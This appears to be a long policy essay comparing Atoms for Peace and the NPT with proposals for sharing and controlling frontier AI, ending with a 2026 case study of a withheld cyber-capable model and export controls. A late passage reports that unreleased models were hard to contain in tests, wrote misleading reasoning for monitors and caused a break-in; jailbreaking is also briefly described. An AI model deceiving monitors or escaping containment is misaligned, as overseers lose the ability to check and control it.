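The United States and Canada had a chance to act together over India. They made their deals for the CIRUS reactor in the spring of 1956, while their diplomats were in Washington negotiating what the IAEA's inspectors would be allowed to do. They could have made the deals conditional on India agreeing to accept those inspectors later. Homi Bhabha might well have refused and looked elsewhere, but few countries could have offered him a reactor of that size in 1956.

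Waiting for inspectors would have meant losing little electricity, since nearly all the reactors on offer were for research. The IAEA adopted its first inspection rules in 1961. Turkey, the first country to sign an agreement, did not have a working reactor until 1962.

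## Proposals to copy the nuclear bargain for AI, 2019 to 2026

Several researchers have proposed that the United States and its allies share the benefits of artificial intelligence with countries that accept limits on it. They took the idea from nuclear agreements, and some also borrowed the name Atoms for Peace. Most want to limit frontier AI models, the most capable in existence at a given time. A company trains such a model by running many thousands of specialised chips for months. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Weights are easy to copy, but very few companies can make the chips, so most proposals rely on controlling chips.

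The full nuclear bargain came with the NPT, which offered civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb and accepted inspection. In his 1953 speech, Eisenhower had asked for almost nothing in return, so an AI policy based on that speech alone would mean sharing the technology first and settling the limits later, much as Canada did with India's CIRUS reactor.

### "AI for Peace" and "Chips for Peace"

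In *AI for Peace*, an early proposal, Patrick Roberts (2019) suggested promising AI for farming and medicine to countries that joined global controls. Roberts, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation who had worked on the NPT at the State Department, was answering a call for ideas from an American commission on AI and national security. He mainly wanted to control military AI, with rules such as keeping humans responsible for decisions to kill and ensuring that people could switch a system off. He conceded that India and Pakistan had used technology from Atoms for Peace in their weapons programmes, but thought the inspections that followed had made the world safer.

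Roberts wrote that AI code was already too widely available for the NPT's rules against possession and transfer to work. This also meant he had little to withhold from a country that rejected the controls, since its government could probably have found farming software elsewhere.

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, built on these controls. Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a group led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments:

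- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities before release.
- They would share the benefits of safe models, especially with poorer members that would otherwise gain little.
- They would keep non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk models, by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing and by protecting weights from theft.

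The benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting it. A central body would set standards and check compliance, but each government would regulate its own companies. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models. O'Keefe thought the group could enforce its rules because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

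O'Keefe also warned that a badly designed scheme might let a state "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as chips or model weights. Canada and the United States had this problem with CIRUS. O'Keefe wanted sharing to help the recipient but remain safe for the supplier if the recipient left the agreement, and he admitted that nobody had yet designed the tools for this.

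Some of the benefits he listed are safer than others. A supplier can cut off subsidised use of a model that runs on its own computers, much as the AEC could stop deliveries of enriched fuel, but a supplier cannot recall weights, cash or training. However, a government that wants to be independent will most value the things a supplier cannot take away. India and Japan already felt this way about American uranium in 1957.

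### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which also treated chips as the counterpart of uranium. National laws would first require companies to report any training run above a set amount of computing. An International AI Agency would then develop common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield took this dual mandate, to promote a technology and to police it, from the IAEA's statute.

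A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by barring members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield modelled this on an article of the NPT that restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. He also suggested that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together, as the United States had developed the F-35 fighter with allied money and private contractors. The joint project partly resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear plants under one authority, but the only countries in it would be the United States and its allies.

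Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a customer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. The AEC had similar leverage over owners of reactors that needed enriched fuel, but not over CIRUS, because India made its own fuel. Similarly, China is now trying to make its own advanced chips, which Belfield expected to take years or even decades. O'Keefe thought that if China succeeded, his scheme would be much weaker unless China joined it.

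Engineers might be able to give suppliers more control over chips than they had over reactors. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which shows roughly how far away it is. Another makes a chip stop working unless it regularly receives digital permission, so a supplier could disable stolen chips remotely. If this worked, a country that left the agreement could not simply keep using the chips it had received. O'Keefe cautioned that nobody yet knew how well such features would withstand a determined government.

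The table separates what each writer took from Eisenhower's speech from what came later.

| Proposal | Taken from the 1953 speech | Taken from later nuclear institutions | What a country that refused would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, "AI for Peace" | Sharing for farming and medicine under American leadership | Inspection, and the NPT's exchange of technology for restraint | Peaceful applications, many of which it could get elsewhere |
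| O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace" | Using an early technical lead to offer benefits and set rules | IAEA standards and inspections, and the NPT's exchange | Advanced chips, cloud computing and frontier models |
| Belfield's institutions | An international agency that spreads the benefits | The IAEA's inspections and the NPT's conditions on exports | Large quantities of the best chips |

### One agency to promote and police

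In 2023 several companies and world leaders, including the head of the United Nations and the Pope, called for an AI agency like the IAEA. Law and Ho (2023) discussed lessons from the IAEA's double task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*. Combining the two tasks gives countries without the technology a reason to join and accept inspectors. But an agency that exists partly to spread a technology may be slow to find fault with it, and may help the wrong government. Law and Ho cite Fuhrmann's study of civilian nuclear agreements and Brown and Kaplow's study of IAEA aid, both of which link assistance to the pursuit of weapons.

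Belfield is more optimistic. He points out that the IAEA's powers were narrow at first and grew over decades, and he expects an AI agency to develop the same way. That fairly describes the IAEA's inspections, but the agency was much less successful at distributing uranium, because the United States preferred to supply countries directly and choose its own customers. An AI agency would have little to offer if governments and companies did the same.

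### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language publications and sorted the results into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation at home.

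Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that most of the works she read do not depend on the two being alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and they can learn from the differences by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. A third group cites the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments have considered radical ideas before.

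Several of the warnings in her review concern episodes from the 1940s. Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak, and rivals would stay close behind. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy damages a government's own deliberations, as the Oppenheimer panel also complained in 1953. Benjamin Boudreaux concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. O'Keefe and Belfield would both use American and allied control of chips to set the rules, so they have to answer Boudreaux's objection.

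Hatz's defence of the comparison is reasonable, but her method favours it. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendation for AI. Writers who saw no lessons for AI in nuclear history were therefore less likely to have work among the 43 she included. Even so, most of the works she found on an "IAEA for AI" stressed the limits of the IAEA model.

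### The missing weapons-grade line

Hatz is more critical of the bargain itself in a series of blog posts about Atoms for Peace. She and her co-author argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. Nuclear suppliers could offer low-enriched fuel and withhold bomb material. But the same capable AI model might help one user develop a vaccine and another a biological weapon, so a supplier cannot easily allow one use and prevent the other.

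The nuclear threshold of 20 percent enrichment was more arbitrary than it looks today, because AEC staff chose it partly to suit the reactors. But enrichment is closely related to the danger, and uranium enriched to a given level would be about as hard to make into a bomb decades later.

Regulators in the United States and elsewhere have tried to set thresholds for AI based on the amount of computing used in training. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. This amount is easy to measure before a model exists, but it measures only the computing a company used, not what the model can do. Training methods also improve. As a made-up example, if the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three and a half years a company could match a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup>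 calculations with less than a tenth of that amount, well below the threshold. Belfield admits that his plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or companies could spread training over many sites.

Hatz and her co-author would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly. They examine "if-then commitments", which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) also discusses. Early supporters of these commitments encouraged companies to adopt them voluntarily. A company might promise, for example, that if tests show its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until safeguards prevent this. Development continues unless a test reveals one of the dangers agreed in advance.

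This is a better place to draw the line because it concerns what the model can do. It is also a different bargain, because the developer's reward for accepting limits is permission to continue. That offers nothing to a country without a frontier AI company, which would still need a reason to cooperate. The NPT gave non-nuclear states such a reason by promising them civilian technology.

### What inspectors could check

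Someone would also have to run the tests honestly and know what to look for. Hatz and her co-author say it is currently very difficult to verify that an advanced AI system is safe. O'Keefe agrees that nobody knows how to monitor and enforce an AI agreement at an acceptable cost.

Belfield answers critics who call AI intangible software by pointing to the equipment that companies need to train it. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, which would make the site hard to hide. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control is among the 43 works in Hatz's review, also thinks governments could make the problem manageable if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods early. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines how each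 of the IAEA's methods might apply to AI.

Girish Sastry and colleagues, in another of the works Hatz reviewed, note that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also see no close nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. A stolen fuel element leaves the IAEA's count one short, but a count would not reveal that someone had copied a file of weights, because the owner would still have the original. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a company had reported its chips and training runs, but they would need other methods to learn who had the finished model.

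### A general-purpose technology

Some critics reject the non-proliferation model altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, makes three arguments. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable input for them to withhold, because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, AI becomes useful by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

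The argument about general use is the most convincing, and O'Keefe concedes it. Denying a country AI chips could hold back its hospitals and businesses as well as its weapons laboratories. Strict limits on AI would harm ordinary users far more than going without a research reactor did in the 1950s, and their governments would have more reason to evade the limits.

The other two arguments are weaker. The essay calls plutonium and enriched uranium specialised minerals, but both are manufactured, and what was always scarce was the plants to make them and the skill to run those plants. Advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. Nuclear ability is also a matter of degree, as Iran's case shows.

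AI Frontiers recommends working through bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Such bodies suit the many uses of AI in which a company mainly risks harming its own customers. They would do less to restrain a government that wanted a dangerous model and did not care about certification.

A RAND report avoids choosing a single model for all AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with four earlier technologies:

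| If a type of AI is | Vermeer's closest precedent | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology | Governments made international rules, mostly about physical things |
| Of little danger | The internet | Developers and public bodies worked out open standards together |
| Dangerous but cheap and accessible | Genetic engineering | In the 1970s scientists paused risky experiments until they had agreed on guidelines |

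The fourth technology was encryption software, which the American government tried and failed to stop people from distributing. Vermeer therefore advised against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. He also thought the hope of keeping frontier AI to one country might prove as unrealistic as the United States' belief after 1945 that it could keep the bomb to itself.

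Vermeer's approach shows when the nuclear comparison would stop applying. A frontier model may belong in the first row while only a few companies can afford to train it, then move to the third once others can match it cheaply. The controls O'Keefe and Belfield want would be most effective in the years between.

### American policy and the debate in 2026

The United States has tried parts of the bargain, mostly without the international agreement. In January 2025 President Biden's administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and storage of model weights. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. In July CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, urged the government to help partner countries use American AI applications,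 partly so that they would feel less need for their own frontier computing. American officials had made a similar calculation when they kept enriched uranium cheap in the early 1960s.

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations Security Council for international safeguards. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common standards for testing and a way to verify what models can do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the United States wanted its allies "to share in the benefits of this technology" but opposed a new global governance structure. He was offering to share benefits, as in the nuclear bargain, but without the international safeguards. American officials in the 1950s also shared nuclear technology before inspectors were ready, but they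 made customers for reactors and enriched fuel promise not to use them for weapons.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global standards when it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Agreement will be difficult. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) described the two leading AI powers moving further apart that summer.

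Criticism of the comparison continued with *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which argued that nuclear analogies were leading AI policy astray. A sharper objection came from Argentina, which had received nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. In *EE.UU. y otras Grandes Potencias tratarán de meter al genio*, Abel (2026) published a commentary by Daniel Arias, who thinks Eisenhower wanted to profit from nuclear exports controlled by the great powers. Arias recalls an Argentine ambassador's description of the NPT as "the disarmament of the disarmed". He agrees that AI needs an international body, but wants one that the United States manipulates less than the IAEA, and doubts that governments will create it. He sees a more hopeful model in the restraint most countries have shown over chemical and biological weapons, although that restraint can also fail, as it did when Iraq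 used chemical weapons in the 1980s.

Elisabeth Roehrlich, the historian of the IAEA, writes in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that countries make rules for a technology partly to claim leadership in it, both in Eisenhower's time and now. A country receiving the technology has good reason to ask whether the proposed limits would also bind the country that wrote them.

*AI 2040*, a plan by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, proposes limits that would bind everyone. The world would wait until 2040 to build AI that surpasses humans in every way, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Each side's ability to destroy the other's computing capacity would discourage cheating. The plan would share far more knowledge than Eisenhower offered, and it would require more of the leading powers than the NPT, which let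 five countries keep their bombs.

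## What the history suggests about a withheld frontier AI model

In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI each had AI models that they used or tested but did not release to the public. The best known is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. It can find flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that it found thousands of serious flaws within days, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a similar tool.

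By November both companies had stronger models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, but some of the evidence is public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

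### Company models under government control

The AEC owned the enriched uranium it leased abroad in the 1950s, whereas private companies own the withheld models of 2026. No government has announced a comparable model of its own, though government agencies do use the companies' models. The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, got early access to Mythos, and the Treasury asked for access so it could look for flaws in its own systems.

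Relations with the Pentagon were worse, and collapsed after Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. By contrast, General Electric, which made plutonium for the AEC, had no say in how the plutonium was used. A model that a government had trained for itself would restore the situation of 1946, when one public agency could deny access to everyone, including American industry.

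In June the American government showed that it could control a model without owning it. On the 12th it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, access to two new models. These were Mythos 5, which was for approved partners, and Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both off for every customer. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

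Two weeks later the administration let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). In the same week OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that foreign customers could then return too. But the administration continued to influence who got new models, and Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) describes power over access passing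 from the companies to the government.

Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific reason. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was not neutral, since it had lost business, but American law has set out a process of this kind for reactor exports since 1954. Allies that wanted a reactor could read the conditions in advance, whereas allies that wanted Mythos in 2026 had to find out from officials, whose answer changed several times in six months.

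### Who asked for the models

Indian payment companies were among the first to ask for access to Mythos. Ten days after the April announcement, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs among the firms that wanted to test their systems with it. Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters that India's national payments operator and a few banks also sought early access. The Indian government opened talks with Washington and Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, the government wanted equitable access so that Indian infrastructure would not be at a disadvantage.

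European officials argued that banks could not prepare for a tool they had never seen. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the European Union to demand access, and the euro area's finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) quotes Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, who wanted European companies to have such models to protect themselves. The Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University's *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* makes the technical argument that a hacker, whether human or software, finds a computer system's weaknesses better than anything else.

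The White House was then blocking a plan by Anthropic to admit about seventy more organisations. It feared misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for so many users did not yet exist. FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks, also warned that immediate, broad access could overwhelm security incident response teams, because the model would report more problems than they could handle.

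Japan got access quickly, with help from the US Treasury. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that officials from the country's three largest banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 12 May. Three weeks later the Japanese finance minister announced that the government and some financial institutions could use Mythos Preview, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). At about the same time, Anthropic gave some 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name them, so it does not show whether any of the Indian applicants were among them.

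The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September, when it already had OpenAI's latest models, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). ENISA could then test the model itself instead of relying on what Anthropic said about it. But *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a newer model by then, which it did not share with the agency.

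Britain lost access it already had. Leading companies had voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test their models before release, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and wanted American systems secured first. The administration dropped the request in October after lobbying by a British minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work.

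German banks are about as exposed to hackers as Japanese ones, so need does not explain the order in which these countries got access. Japan had a direct arrangement with the Treasury. American officials similarly favoured Turkey, a strong ally, in 1955.

### The pressures of the 1950s and of 2026

#### Commercial demand

American companies in the early 1950s wanted to own reactors but did not know whether the electricity would ever be profitable. AI companies already have customers. The AEC also had no profit to lose when it refused a buyer, whereas AI companies decide for themselves which models to offer. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

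This does not always push a company towards release. A restricted launch can be good advertising, because a buyer of security software may take "dangerous" to mean effective. The Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University makes this point, noting that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in April, although it thinks the alarm over Mythos was justified. A company can also keep its best model and sell what the model produces, as some people in the industry favour. The reactor trade had no close parallel, because the AEC could sell isotopes from its own reactors but could not supply electricity to a distant country such as Turkey.

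#### Resentment among allies

British officials felt cheated in 1946 because they had helped to build the bomb. Europeans in 2026 complained more about dependence. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned in May that the restriction could deepen Europe's reliance on American technology. Two months later, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described allies demanding access while building their own defence AI. India and France had responded similarly to American control of enriched uranium, by planning their own supplies.

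The refusals of 2026 lasted weeks or months, whereas Britain waited years for the 1946 law to change and built its own bomb in the meantime. Britain and Belgium could also bargain with uranium ore. In May, European ministers did not publicly threaten to withhold anything, although some allies make equipment that the AI chip industry needs.

#### Prestige

In the 1950s, prestige gave the United States a reason to share nuclear technology. A reactor in Geneva or near Istanbul advertised American science, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would supply reactors first. An AI company can impress the world without releasing its model, by publishing a proof the model produced that mathematicians can check. Prestige is therefore a weaker reason to release a model than it was to export a reactor.

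Publicity can also exaggerate a lead. After Anthropic presented a bug in the FreeBSD operating system as a discovery by Mythos, Stanislav Fort, who founded a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect it. Detecting a bug that someone has already announced may be easier than finding it unaided, so Fort's test does not show that the small models were as good as Mythos, but it suggests that outsiders should not judge a withheld model by its most famous results.

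#### Rival suppliers

Rivals probably matter more now than they did in 1955. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some American companies have adopted them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model for its automated customer service. He called it good, fast and cheap.

The American government has encouraged its own developers to publish open models, notably in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The AEC reacted similarly when Britain and Canada competed with it in isotopes. But a developer that publishes weights gives up more control than the Soviet Union did when it sold reactors. The Soviet Union made its customers return their used fuel, whereas a Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers, which appeals to customers who lost Fable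 5 overnight in June.

Open models put less pressure on the holder of a withheld one. A company that wants a cheap model for customer service can use a Chinese one, but that does not help a bank that wants the best available tool for finding flaws. The pressure here comes from the models rivals will soon have. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and six months have now passed. The Japanese minister was already describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as similar in ability to Mythos.

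### An ally asks for help with cyber defence

Suppose an ally asks an American company for a withheld model to protect its banks, and the model finds 2,400 serious flaws in the banks' software in its first few days. The banks' engineers can repair 100 a week, so they need 24 weeks. After ten weeks the two governments quarrel over something else, and Washington orders the company to stop helping. By then the engineers have repaired 1,000 flaws, and 1,400 remain.

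| What the ally received | Nuclear counterpart | What the supplier can stop | What the ally keeps after the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Leased fuel | All further use, within hours | The repairs, the list of 1,400 flaws and some experience |
| A copy of the weights | CIRUS | Updates and advice | A working model that it can alter and copy |
| Training for its researchers | Physicists trained at American laboratories | Further courses | The skill, for as long as the people stay |

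#### Hosted access

With hosted access, the model stays on the company's computers, which gives the supplier even tighter control than leasing fuel did. The AEC could refuse the next delivery and ask for its uranium back, but the reactor could still run on the fuel it held. Anthropic turned off two models on the day it received the order. Once access ends, the engineers can keep repairing the flaws on their list, but they cannot use the model to check new software or confirm that their repairs worked.

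The supplier should worry more about the list. Banks in different countries use much of the same software, so many of the 1,400 flaws will exist elsewhere, and the ally's intelligence service could use them to break into foreign systems. The AEC asked customers to return used fuel so that they would not keep the plutonium, but a customer cannot return knowledge of a flaw. The company can reduce the danger by reporting each flaw to the software's maker as soon as the model finds it, because the knowledge loses most of its value once users install the repair.

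Hosted access also lets the company see what the ally asks the model to do. The contract could allow the ally to search for flaws only in software it runs, and the company could check requests against that rule. A promise to use the model for "defensive purposes" would be too vague, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The phrase "peaceful purposes" in the CIRUS contracts had the same weakness.

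The ally also has reason to hesitate, because it would be sending information about its banks' weaknesses to a foreign company that might keep a record of it. Anthropic keeps data from Fable customers for thirty days so that it can investigate misuse.

#### A copy of the weights

If the ally had its own copy, the quarrel would matter much less. The ally could finish the repairs and keep checking new software for as long as it had chips to run the model. It could also remove the safeguards and look for flaws in other countries' systems. India had this kind of independence with CIRUS once it could make its own fuel and heavy water.

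A model is easier to copy than a reactor. India took 25 years to follow CIRUS with a larger research reactor, while the ally could copy the file quickly and give it to anyone. But a model loses its lead quickly. Plutonium from CIRUS was as good for a bomb in 1998 as in 1974, while a model that is exceptional in 2026 may be ordinary within two years. By then, software makers will also have repaired many of the flaws it can find.

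The Indian government has asked for something between these two forms. According to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*, it wants Claude models to run on computers in India because officials think banks and telecoms should not depend on machines under foreign jurisdiction. If the company controlled those computers and could erase the weights from abroad, the arrangement would be close to ordinary hosted access. If the government could seize the machines before the company erased the weights, it might get a copy. The two sides would need to settle this before the weights arrived.

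#### Training

The company could instead teach the ally's engineers. If training twenty more people let the banks repair another 25 flaws a week, they would finish the remaining 1,400 in about eleven weeks instead of fourteen. The company could not take this skill back after a quarrel, just as the AEC could not take back the training it gave.

The risk of teaching an ally's people depends on the subject. The AEC's courses on reactors brought a country closer to a bomb than those on isotopes did. Courses in testing models and repairing software mainly help defenders. Learning to train a frontier model would help the ally build its own, although the ally would also need many thousands of advanced chips.

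Hosted access and training in repair work would give this ally most of the defensive benefit and leave the supplier with little to regret. The ally might still refuse, because Washington could end the service at any time. The June order cut off both allied and American customers over what Anthropic described as a narrow weakness in one model's safeguards. If the American government does this more often, its allies will have more reason to want copies or to build their own models.

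### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison assumes that a supplier's refusal works. Refusing to export enriched uranium worked because a country without an enrichment plant could not get the material any other way. Soviet spies in the 1940s could send home designs but not the plants. Someone who copies a model's weights, however, has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

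Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not "prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". Unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos soon after its limited launch, though they could only use the model and did not get its weights. If Irving is right, a company could withhold a model from banks in allied countries and still have it stolen by a hostile intelligence service.

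Uranium also had to be rationed, because a gram sent to Brazil could not go to Japan. Another user of an AI model takes up computing time, which can be scarce, but does not use up the model itself. A company that refuses an ally access therefore has to defend the refusal on grounds of safety or policy, and the ally is more likely to take it as an insult.

A frontier model also differs from reactor fuel as a product. Fuel has one use, and the training that came with it was a separate service, while a model offers general skill directly. The same model can find flaws, explain them to a beginner, write the fixes and help with research on the next model. A customer can also train a smaller model on a hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The customer keeps the smaller model if the supplier cuts off access, so hosted access is less revocable than leased fuel, and the supplier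 has to watch for distillation.

Fable 5 was an attempt to separate the safe uses from the dangerous ones, as the consultants of 1946 had hoped to do with "denatured" reactor fuel. A user can sometimes get round a model's safeguards by rephrasing a request, which is known as jailbreaking. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently prevent this completely. Its testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal method, and it tried to make such methods hard to discover and to catch the people who used them. These measures give some protection while the model stays on the company's computers, but little once someone has the weights and can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

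The largest difference is that the holder of a withheld model may not control it. The people who spoke to Mills said that the strongest internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some wrote misleading versions of the reasoning that monitors read to check on them. Unreleased models have already caused real incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Nothing in the history of Atoms for Peace helps with this problem, because the AEC's plutonium and uranium could not act on their own.

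In the 1950s the United States wanted to check what its customers did with their reactors, whereas in 2026 Britain and the European Union wanted to check the supplier's own model, partly to learn how dangerous it was. When the White House told companies to keep new models from British testers, it removed an outside check on the models as well as a benefit to an ally. Keeping that check is a reason to give foreign testers access even when nobody else abroad gets it.

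### How widely to release a model, and when

The case for wide release starts with how few organisations had access. After the June expansion about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, while Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months. Everyone else had to wait for the companies in the scheme to issue repairs, and no partner was checking the software a small bank had written for itself. Flaws remain even when few people can find them, and a criminal group with a similar model would look first at the organisations that never had one.

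Holding a model back also concentrates power. Between June and October, a few American officials decided which banks, companies and allied governments could use the best tools, often without publishing their reasons. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and Dragos, an American industrial security company, kept Mythos Preview throughout the June cut-off, unlike organisations in Europe. Companies that keep their best models to themselves may also use them to extend their lead, with fewer outsiders able to notice mistakes. The heads of the wartime laboratories gave a similar warning about secrecy in 1945.

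A company can release a model widely without publishing the weights. It can sell hosted access to almost anyone, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Supporters of open weights correctly reply that this leaves the company and its government in charge. Their argument is strongest for models no better than what attackers already have, because publishing those adds little danger and frees users from a supplier who might cut them off.

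One argument for withholding a model is that software takes time to repair. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. If anyone could use the model on the day the company finished it, attackers could start on the same day as the engineers, and they would need only one unrepaired flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the April restriction because the software industry needed time to prepare.

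In June Anthropic added that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A company that waits can still release the model later, but it can never take back weights it has published. Canada faced a similar problem in 1960, when it asked for checks on a reactor it had already promised. If the employees who spoke to Mills are right that nobody can reliably control the strongest models, then giving such a model to thousands of organisations would multiply the number of places where it could cause harm. The case for withholding those models is much stronger than it was for Mythos Preview, and it also supports limits on how the company itself uses them.

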